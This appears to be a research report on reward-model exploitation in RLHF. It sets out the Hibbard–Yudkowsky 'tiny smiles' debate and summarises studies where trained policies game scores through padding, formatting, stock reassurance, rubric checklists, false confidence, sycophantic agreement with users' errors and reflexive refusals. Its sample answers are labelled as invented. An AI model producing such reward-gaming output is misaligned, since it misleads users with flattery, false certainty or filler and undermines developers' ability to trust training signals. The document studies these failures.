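# What text that exploits reward models looks like, and what it says about the "tiny smiles" argument

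## What is a reward model, and what did the tiny-smiles argument claim?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how well people would like the response. Chatbot developers build one by collecting people's choices between pairs of texts and fitting the model to those choices. They then train a separate language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. As practitioners know well, the score follows human judgement only roughly, so a language model trained hard enough to raise the score will produce *exploitative output*, which is text that scores higher than its quality deserves.

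The form of exploitative output matters to an older argument about artificial intelligence. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that a machine that learned from examples to value human smiles might end up filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He had no such machine to examine, but developers now do something similar on a small scale whenever they train a scorer on examples and then optimize a second system to score higher.

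### From human choices to a single score

Nobody can write a formula for a good wedding speech or a good answer to a question about tenancy law. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents preference data as the substitute for such a formula. Each item consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one a rater chose.

To build the scorer, a developer usually starts from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). At each token, the network computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarizes the text so far. The network normally uses the hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the developer adds a small linear layer that computes the score as a weighted sum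 of the numbers in the hidden state at the last token. The scorer therefore starts with what the network learned about language in pretraining, and only the added layer is new.

The next step is to make the scores agree with the raters. Here developers rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, a positive number, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes:

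P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. When A scores 2 points more than B, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. A lead of 4 points gives about 98%.

Only the difference between scores is meaningful. Scores of 7 and 5 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 100, and a score of 7 alone doesn't show whether a response is good. Raters also compare only responses to the same prompt, so the data don't determine how scores on different prompts relate.

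For each pair, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen response scored 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it scored 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. Developers usually make a single pass through the data, because repeated passes make the network more likely to memorise particular pairs.

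The loss depends only on texts in the preference data, but the trained model gives a score to any text, including a string of random characters that no rater would ever see. Its scores for texts outside that data depend on how the network generalises, which training does not directly constrain.

The raters themselves are a second source of looseness. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. According to the lecture, essentially none of the conditions hold for RLHF. Raters change their minds during and after labelling, the framing of a question sways them, and they care about several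 qualities that the reward model has to combine into one number. This is good reason to expect some gap between the score and what people want, but it doesn't show what text would look like where the two differ.

Instead of fitting a reward model, some developers use an LLM judge, a language model that follows written instructions to grade or compare responses. It fills the same role in training, but its errors may differ.

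### Training against the score

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and the *starting model* is the policy as it was before this stage of training. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No human reads these responses, so the raters influence the policy only through the reward model's scores.

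Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which reduces the score as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. They then train the policy to increase the score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number they pick. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes a response than the starting model did. If the policy has become a hundred times as likely to write a particular response, that logarithm is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty on the response is about 0.46 points of score. The penalty is far larger for a response that the starting model would practically never have written.

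*Overoptimization* is training past the point where a higher score still means a better response. Lambert describes a typical curve in which the training score keeps climbing while the quality that developers care about rises, peaks and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score only approximates the quality developers want.

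One way to detect the divergence is to hold back some of the preference data. In an experiment that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against the first model and used the second as a check. By about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score had stopped carrying over to the second's. The test is lenient because reward models fitted to the same raters can share errors, which a comparison between them won't reveal.

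Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward model can only approximate what people want. He says a policy may drift into wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or it may repeat rare tokens that raise the score because of some quirk in the reward model's training.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed a scheme with the same two-stage structure, years before anyone applied it to language models. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote it as a column for a computer graphics journal about how to protect people from machines much more intelligent than themselves. He rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he feared a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He argued that learning machines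 need values to reinforce their behaviour, so their makers should supply good ones. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their innate emotional values, reinforcing behaviour positively when people are happy and negatively when they are not.

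The recogniser in this scheme corresponds to the reward model, and the more complex machine to the policy. The main difference is that Hibbard's recogniser would evaluate people in the world, whereas a reward model evaluates text. Hibbard also saw part of the danger in a single score. He warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because that might reinforce behaviour that led to the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred that the machine value each person, as a mother values each of her children.

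In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which used Hibbard's passage as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, and the machine had the power, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

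In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists on 5 June, Hibbard (2006) raised three objections. First, he had never said that the recogniser should be a neural network of the kind Yudkowsky criticised. Second, by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, people could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that recogniser "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. Third, his 2004 paper had already replaced the hard-wired recogniser with two learning processes, one that keeps learning what happiness is from human agreement and another that learns behaviour based on that definition.

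Yudkowsky (2006) maintained in a reply the next day that the problem applied to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in general. He wrote that calling the machine "fooled" measures it against an outcome that exists only in its programmers' minds. The machine does not review its code and reject it if it seems mistaken, because the AI "*is* the code". He argued that while the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so trainers never get the chance to label one "not a smile". Once it can make them, it can make so many that the trainers' frowns count for little.

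The sharpest disagreement came a week later, over what it means to tell two things apart. In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) granted that a superintelligence, or even an ordinary network, could distinguish a molecular smiley face from a smiling person, since the images differ and a simple test for equality will separate them. But he argued that the labels "wanted" and "unwanted" are not in the images and have to come from whoever is sorting them. He thought the 2004 revision had the same fault, with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of tiny faces.

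Hibbard (2006) replied on 15 June that people agree about classifications well enough to understand one another, and are nearly unanimous that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if its reinforcement for learning classifications is based on agreement with them. By then he had explicitly repudiated the hard-wired recogniser of 2001. He was blunter in his public statement, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), where he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face, which he said showed a "preference for drama over reason".

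The charge of contradiction fails as an answer to criticism of the 2001 design. In that design, a fairly simple machine learns the recogniser and engineers then freeze it, so the later machine's intelligence does not improve it. A brilliant machine could know that a molecule is not a person and still receive reinforcement for the molecule. Hibbard's appeal to consensus is stronger. People learn words like "human" from a limited number of examples and mostly agree about cases they have never met, so at least one kind of learner extends its categories in the human way. Yudkowsky's reasoning is compatible with such a learner but shows that the examples alone do not guarantee one. How a particular machine extends a particular category is largely an empirical question, and in 2006 neither man had a relevant machine to test.

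### "Magical Categories"

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky sets out his side of the dispute. He opens the technical part with a story about the US Army that he had heard in several versions and never managed to trace. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then classifies another 100 photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon tries it on its own photographs and gets results no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect clouds. Yudkowsky calls this a parable that may or may not be fact, so it has no weight as evidence, but it illustrates how a classifier can pass a fair-looking test on held-back examples and still have learned something other than what its makers intended.

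A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is any way of dividing those images into positive and negative, there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of labelled examples is compatible with an astronomical number of them. The learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations to others, determines which one it learns.

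Yudkowsky illustrates this with two datasets. The first is labeled, with three smiles marked positive and several frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. The machine then "grows up into a superintelligence" and is given the second dataset, which is unlabeled and includes things absent from its training.

| Items | Label in training | Classification the makers want | Rival classification |
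|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| A new smile | None | Positive | Positive |
| Molecular smiley faces | None | Negative | Positive |
| Galaxies, nanofactories, new frowns and cats | None | Negative | Negative |

Both classifications fit the training labels perfectly and differ only on the molecular smiley faces, which none of the labels cover. The counting argument proves only that the data do not single out the intended classification. It does not show that any actual learner would learn the other one, because that depends on the learner's bias, and a count of possible concepts contains no information about that bias.

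Yudkowsky accused Hibbard of two fallacies. The first was underestimating the complexity of a concept that people developed for the sake of its value. The boundary of "smile", as Hibbard used the word, depends on many human values, and people may have to work out parts of it when a new kind of case comes up. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody then was on life support and the considerations that matter in her case played no part in sorting the pictures.

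Yudkowsky called the second fallacy anthropomorphic optimism. He argued that Hibbard searches for plans with his own mind, which ranks counting molecules as smiles very low, and so cannot believe that a more intelligent mind would rank it differently. The essay's title is Yudkowsky's term for the resulting habit of using simple words such as "good" or "happy" as though they conveyed to the machine everything their user has in mind.

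Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a perfect recogniser whose classifications match his for every human facial expression. The outcome is still a disaster. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it would tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make endless copies. The machine has learned the concept of a smile correctly, and the mistake was choosing smiles as the goal. This failure is different from the molecular one, though the essay describes both within a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky later returned to the molecular version, for instance in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

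### Three claims and two kinds of output

People who cite tiny smiles often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that the learned score departs from what its makers wanted. Hardly anyone who works with reward models denies this, and overoptimization could not occur without it. A departure can be undramatic. In the tank story, the network misclassifies ordinary photographs of forest on an overcast day, much like the ones it trained on.

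Another claim is that the *optimum* lies far from the training examples, as molecular smiley faces lie far from photographs of people. The optimum is the text or distribution of texts that a given scoring and training procedure favours most. Whether the claim is true depends on the training procedure as well as the scorer, because a KL penalty can outweigh even an enormous raw score for a distant text. It also depends on what "far" means. An answer twenty times longer than anything the raters saw is far from the data in length but may be familiar in every other respect.

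The last claim is that people would not recognise the optimum as an instance of what they were teaching. A face wired into a permanent smile is very far from the training examples, but anyone would still recognise it, with horror, as a smile. Even the molecular case is not clear-cut, because a smiley face is a human drawing of a smile, and Yudkowsky observes that someone sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling although she is only paint. But nobody would recognise a molecular smiley face as a happy person. Writers still disagree about whether Yudkowsky's argument requires the claim that people would not recognise the optimum.

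In this report, *mundane output* is exploitative text that a reader recognises as an exaggerated form of ordinary human writing. Lambert's wordy, confident answers are an example, since people wrote that way long before reward models. *Alien output* is exploitative text that a reader cannot recognise as an attempt at the task, such as a rare token repeated down the page. The distinction is sometimes unclear, because a response can begin as sensible prose and turn into nonsense halfway through, and because readers differ in what they can make sense of.

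Both kinds of output score higher than they deserve, but neither term describes a text's worth. How much harm a text does depends on what readers do with it. A clear, well-organised answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug is recognisable as medical advice, and a patient may follow it. A page of one repeated token is useless, but nearly everyone who sees it will know that at once and ask again.

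## What changes in text trained to please a reward model?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can freeze cooked rice, and the starting model answers: "Yes. Cool it quickly, seal it in a bag and eat it within a month." Few readers need more than that. Training against a reward model can still change the answer in several ways, and researchers have measured most of them one at a time. (The sample answers below are illustrations and come from no actual model.)

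### Longer answers

After training, the answer might run like this:

> Yes, you can absolutely freeze cooked rice! Freezing is a convenient way to save leftovers, and many people find that it makes weeknight meals easier. Start by cooking the rice and letting it cool. Then put it into a suitable container and place the container in the freezer. When you are ready to eat the rice, take it out and heat it thoroughly.

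The new answer is about four times as long, and it has lost the quick cooling and the one-month limit.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of a rising reward score comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method, with a KL penalty. WebGPT has general questions with answers that people had compared. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided which answer counted as better. RLCD has conversations for which a language model was instructed to write both good and bad replies. Average response length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

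To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the starting model's scores with the trained policy's inside each bin. Answers in the same bin are about equally long, so length can explain very little of an improvement within it. On WebGPT, improvement within bins made up only 2% of the total gain in score. The share was much higher on Stack, possibly because the starting model's answers there were already close to the length limit and the policy had little room to add more.

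They then removed the reward model and rewarded only length. The reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. If L is 156 tokens, an answer of that length scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Setting | Share of score gain not explained by length | Win rate, trained on reward model | Win rate, trained on length only | Win rate, longest of 8 untrained answers |
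|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length must have changed something besides length. As the last column shows, the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens on WebGPT and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight untrained answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won. A preference for long answers can't explain that difference, though Singhal and colleagues warn that simulated raters may have a length bias. They suspect that the KL penalty contributed, because it penalizes repetitive filler and so may push the policy to lengthen its answers with extra description. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely moved on Stack.

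In some settings, the reward models had learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between score and length dropped from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance.

Developers have since worked on length bias, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length and a correct solution padded to an average of 477 words. An older reward model was no better than chance at picking the correct solution when lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models sometimes scored a short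 wrong solution above a long correct one. But on a broader set of prompts, one newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between score and length. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers to open questions often contain more.

### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Training can also leave the content of the rice answer alone and change its layout:

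> **Short answer:** Yes! ✅
>
> - **Cool** the rice quickly
> - **Seal** it in a bag
> - **Eat** it within a month

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) first counted such features in existing preference data. In a set of conversations judged by human users, 7.6% of the preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. In data judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These counts can't isolate the effect of layout, because a response with bold text may also have better content.

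So they built matched pairs by collecting responses that contained a given feature and removing only that feature. Seven scorers then chose between the two versions. Each feature had 200 pairs, and ties counted as half a win. If a feature had no effect on a scorer, the scorer would choose the version with it about 50% of the time.

| Scorer | How it works | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
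| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained to write verdicts | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model | Compares two responses directly | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| FsfairX | Standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | Scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
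| Zephyr | Score computed from a trained policy's probabilities | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

Six of the seven scorers strongly favour bold text. Their preference for emojis ranges from 15% to 97.25%, so a policy trained against FsfairX would tend to use fewer emojis, while one trained against Skywork-Critic would use more. The features a policy exaggerates therefore depend on the scorer. OffsetBias shows that such biases are hard to fix, since the retraining that reduced its other biases left it with a stronger bias towards lists than FsfairX had.

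Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added back a few pairs in which the version with the feature always won. Before the addition, the reward model chose bold text in 57.5% of matched pairs and lists in 51%. Adding no more than about 500 pairs, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, raised those figures to 88% and 77.5%. For lists, adding just 0.14% raised the figure to 71.5%.

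Policies trained against the biased reward models then used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the policy trained in rounds, writing new responses for the reward model to score each time, than when it learned from one fixed batch. After one round with 20,000 pairs, it was about as biased as a policy trained on a fixed batch of 60,000, and later rounds made it more biased. Zhang and colleagues explain that adding asterisks is a much easier way to raise a score than improving an argument.

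People who repair reward models still work on the same features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for length, bold text and exclamation marks, and adds the number of paragraph breaks to the list.

### Reassurance and refusals

A third change is stock comfort. The rice answer might become "It's completely normal to wonder about this. Yes, you can freeze rice. You are taking good care of yourself, and I'm here if you want to talk."

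*Constitutional AI* (2022) is the classic report, and describes a training method developed by Anthropic. A language model compared pairs of responses according to written principles about harm, and the reward model learned from its choices and from human choices about helpfulness. Policies trained too long against this reward model became too harsh in answering harmful prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke bad behaviour. In one sample, someone asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy firmly says no and explains why, then tells the person that they are worthy exactly as they are and offers to listen.

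This observation comes from reading samples of responses to provocative prompts, without a count, so it doesn't show that over-trained models comfort everyone who asks an ordinary question. It helped to reword the principles to discourage overreaction and to average the judge's choices over 16 principles. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and policies learned to write more extreme responses. Limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the policies less extreme.

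Anthropic's earlier models had a different stock response to sensitive questions, something like "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* attributes the habit to the raters' instructions, which were to choose the more harmless response. A refusal is about as harmless as a response can be. When later raters were told to prefer thoughtful engagement over evasion, the harmlessness scores of models trained on the older data fell in the later stages of training.

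### Checklists that reward additions

Many developers now replace a single score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric for the rice question might give points for naming the bacterium that grows in warm rice, explaining how to reheat it, and advising anyone who feels ill to see a doctor. The policy learns to include all three, whether or not the person asked for them.

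Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared its responses with the starting model's. In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, the three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The responses became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

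Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves are a cause. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts, disclaimers and formatting that a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can ramble or mislead. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with different weights to test the explanation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points to the safety criteria, which carry 8.4% of the weight in the same rubrics. A policy can satisfy a criterion such as advising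 the user to consult a healthcare provider by appending a stock sentence, without reasoning about safety.

Shortening the responses doesn't fix this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a variant whose responses were 42% shorter scored no better for appropriateness. The paper calls length "the vehicle, not the cause" and attributes the problem to adding up separate points. Its comparison of training methods supports that explanation. A model that imitated example answers released with the rubrics scored 66.3 for appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. A model trained with the rubrics as a reward scored 25.3, even after the criteria were reweighted.

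### Hedging and confidence

Studies have found that training against a reward model can push a model either to drop its hedges or to add more. For example, a model asked when a local bridge opened might write "I think it was 1887, but I'm not certain" before this training. Afterward, it might write "It opened in 1887" or "It may possibly have opened around the late nineteenth century, although sources could vary."

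Most of the evidence about factual answers shows a preference for blunt statements. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward-model scores of 4.03 for statements with no comment on their own reliability, 0.82 for statements with a marker of certainty such as "I'm sure that", and −1.86 for statements with a hedge. Human raters were also biased against hedges, but showed no bias towards markers of certainty.

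*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested responses that had to state a confidence level. The same response scored higher when a high confidence rating followed it, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected it.

Recent reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to factual and reasoning questions. A wrong answer should score higher with this hedge than without it, because the hedge warns the reader, but all five reward models scored it lower. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried the hedge. Another test checked whether the confidence level each model scored highest (low, medium or high) tracked the answer's correctness. The correlations ranged from about zero to 0.35.

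Hedged advice can also receive a lower reward. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes training environments in which the policy can game a user's approval. When the researchers read samples with unexpected rewards, they noticed that many low-reward ones contained cautious phrases, refusals or advice to see a therapist, while some high-reward ones opened very positively.

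Other scorers reward hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a reward model trained on pairs in which the chosen response was longer and more hedged than the rejected one. That training raised the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging from 0.07 to 0.26. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), an LLM judge checks image captions claim by claim against the picture. A caption that says "possibly a ferry" is harder to mark wrong than one that says "a ferry", so a policy can protect its score by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore adds a penalty that allows a few uncertain phrases, more in longer captions, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one over the limit, so five too many cut the reward to about 61% of its original value.

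Most of these results are compatible because "hedging" covers several kinds of text. An answer that expresses doubt tends to score lower when the scorer compares it with a plain answer to the same question. Vagueness raises the score when the judge deducts points for false claims but can't deduct them for empty ones. Advice to see a doctor raises the score when the rubric includes it, but may lower the score when it's based on the user's approval.

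A biased reward model also doesn't guarantee a biased policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models that had penalised hedges, and the policy's stated confidence did not change. When they added a penalty of 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, responses got shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because once length was penalised, the policy raised its score through another feature that the reward model happened to favour.

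### Verbal habits

Some changes add only a few words. For example, "The test measures reading speed" becomes "The test measures reading speed rather than comprehension", even though nobody had suggested it measured comprehension.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted this construction in research papers on language technology. Its rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. They also had OpenAI models rewrite 200 papers from 2019 from their titles and abstracts. The human originals used the phrase 0.11 times per 1,000 words. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it 0.08 times, and GPT-6 Sol used it 1.98 times, with at least one instance in every paper. When GPT-6 Sol revised its drafts, it used the phrase slightly less often but more often expressed the same contrast by ending a sentence with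 a comma and "not" followed by the rejected alternative. A separate industry study they cite puts GPT-6 Astra's overall rate of such corrective phrasing at about 12 times the human rate.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also looked for the habit's origin. Raters in open preference datasets favoured responses that contained the phrase, and open reward models gave higher scores to sentences that had it. In one dataset, the models writing the responses had been given instructions at random, which allowed a fair comparison, and telling the models to be honest made them use the phrase more. The researchers conjecture that comparing single responses hides the drawback of repetition. A rater may credit one careful disclaimer but never has to read forty of them in a row.

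The evidence for the conjecture is incomplete. When the researchers ran the same writing task with three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of training, the phrase became no more common after preference training. Only commercial models used it heavily, and outsiders can't inspect their preference data.

The cause of differences in punctuation is similarly hard to identify. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counts 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.09 from Claude Opus 4.6, 6.95 from DeepSeek V3 and none from Meta's Llama models, and credits the differences to RLHF. These companies differ in much more than their RLHF, so comparing their models provides weak evidence. A comparison within one model family is better, and Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before Meta's later training and none after it. This shows that later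 training can remove a habit, but it doesn't isolate the reward model's effect.

### Which changes exaggerate a virtue?

A feature exaggerates a virtue if a smaller amount of it, in the right place, would have helped the reader. Length clearly qualifies, since a thorough answer often has to be long. Lists and bold text also qualify because they help people follow instructions in order, as do links that lead to something relevant. An emoji may add warmth, but it is hard to see what a green tick adds to the rice answer. "Rather than" is useful when a reader might really assume the rejected alternative. Two of the study's authors annotated uses of the phrase and found almost none of those from 2019 annoying, compared with about one in ten from 2026.

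*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how the placement of hedges affects how often people accept what an AI partner tells them. When the researchers placed hedges only on the partner's mistakes, acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct statements did not change significantly. When the system decided where to hedge, it was right 69% of the time, and acceptance of the correct statements it wrongly hedged dropped from 87% to 49%. The overall effects of this second design were not statistically significant, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but a hedge has to track real doubt to be useful. If a policy hedges every sentence, it exaggerates caution, and readers can no longer use its hedges to tell which statements are doubtful.

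Unwarranted confidence fails the test. "It opened in 1887" is a good sentence if the date is right and the model has reason to believe it. If the model has no such reason, the sentence leaves out a warning the reader needed, and a smaller amount of false certainty would not have served them better.

Text trained to please a reward model can also agree with a user's mistake, a milder form of the flattery that made ChatGPT notorious in 2025. If a user says they believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, "The capital is Canberra" becomes "You're right, it's Sydney." Fein and colleagues tested this on questions where each reward model picked the correct answer when the user offered no opinion. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it on between 24% and 63% of those questions. Politeness and respect for the user's view are virtues, but the trained response imitates them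 by giving up a correct answer.

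## Do the rewarded features come from human raters or from the reward model's errors?

Suppose a reward model scores a bulleted answer above the same answer in plain sentences. The raters may have preferred bullets, or the reward model may have picked up a bias that the raters didn't have. The policy will write bullets either way, but the remedy differs. Better data or a better network may correct the reward model's own error, but if the bias comes from the raters, a more accurate reward model will only reproduce it more faithfully.

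Yudkowsky's two disasters differ in the same way. Faces are wired into permanent smiles because the AI's designers chose the wrong goal, whereas the molecular smiley faces appear because the AI learned the wrong concept. Knowing where the rewarded features come from therefore helps show which failure today's reward models resemble.

### People and reward models judging the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people with reward models on five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

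A plain answer about the benefits of exercise might mention healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version in their example begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and goes on to adipocytes. For sycophancy, the questions had to express an opinion the answer could flatter, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology, which need detailed answers.

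Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork, scored the same pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between the versions.

The study uses two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a scorer chooses the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the scorer's choice differs from the human majority's. Suppose people choose the longer version in the first five of ten pairs and a reward model chooses it in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but their choices differ on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%.

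| Feature | How often reward models preferred it | How often people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Structure caused the least conflict, at about 15%, because people chose lists nearly as often as the models did. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority in more than half of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with which response was chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so on the whole people mildly disliked the features that the reward model favoured.

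The LLM judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, well above the human rate. The trained reward models stayed close to the human rate, so replacing one with an LLM judge could make flattery worse.

The human judgments are noisy. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the lowest possible average is about 67%. Length scored 71.9%, so the raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Even a flawless reward model would disagree with some of these narrow majorities. But random votes would pull the rate at which people chose the longer version towards 50%, so noise can't explain why they chose it only a third of the time. The vagueness result is also weaker because the researchers, who already had a view about vagueness, judged those pairs themselves. They did so because the questions needed specialist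 knowledge.

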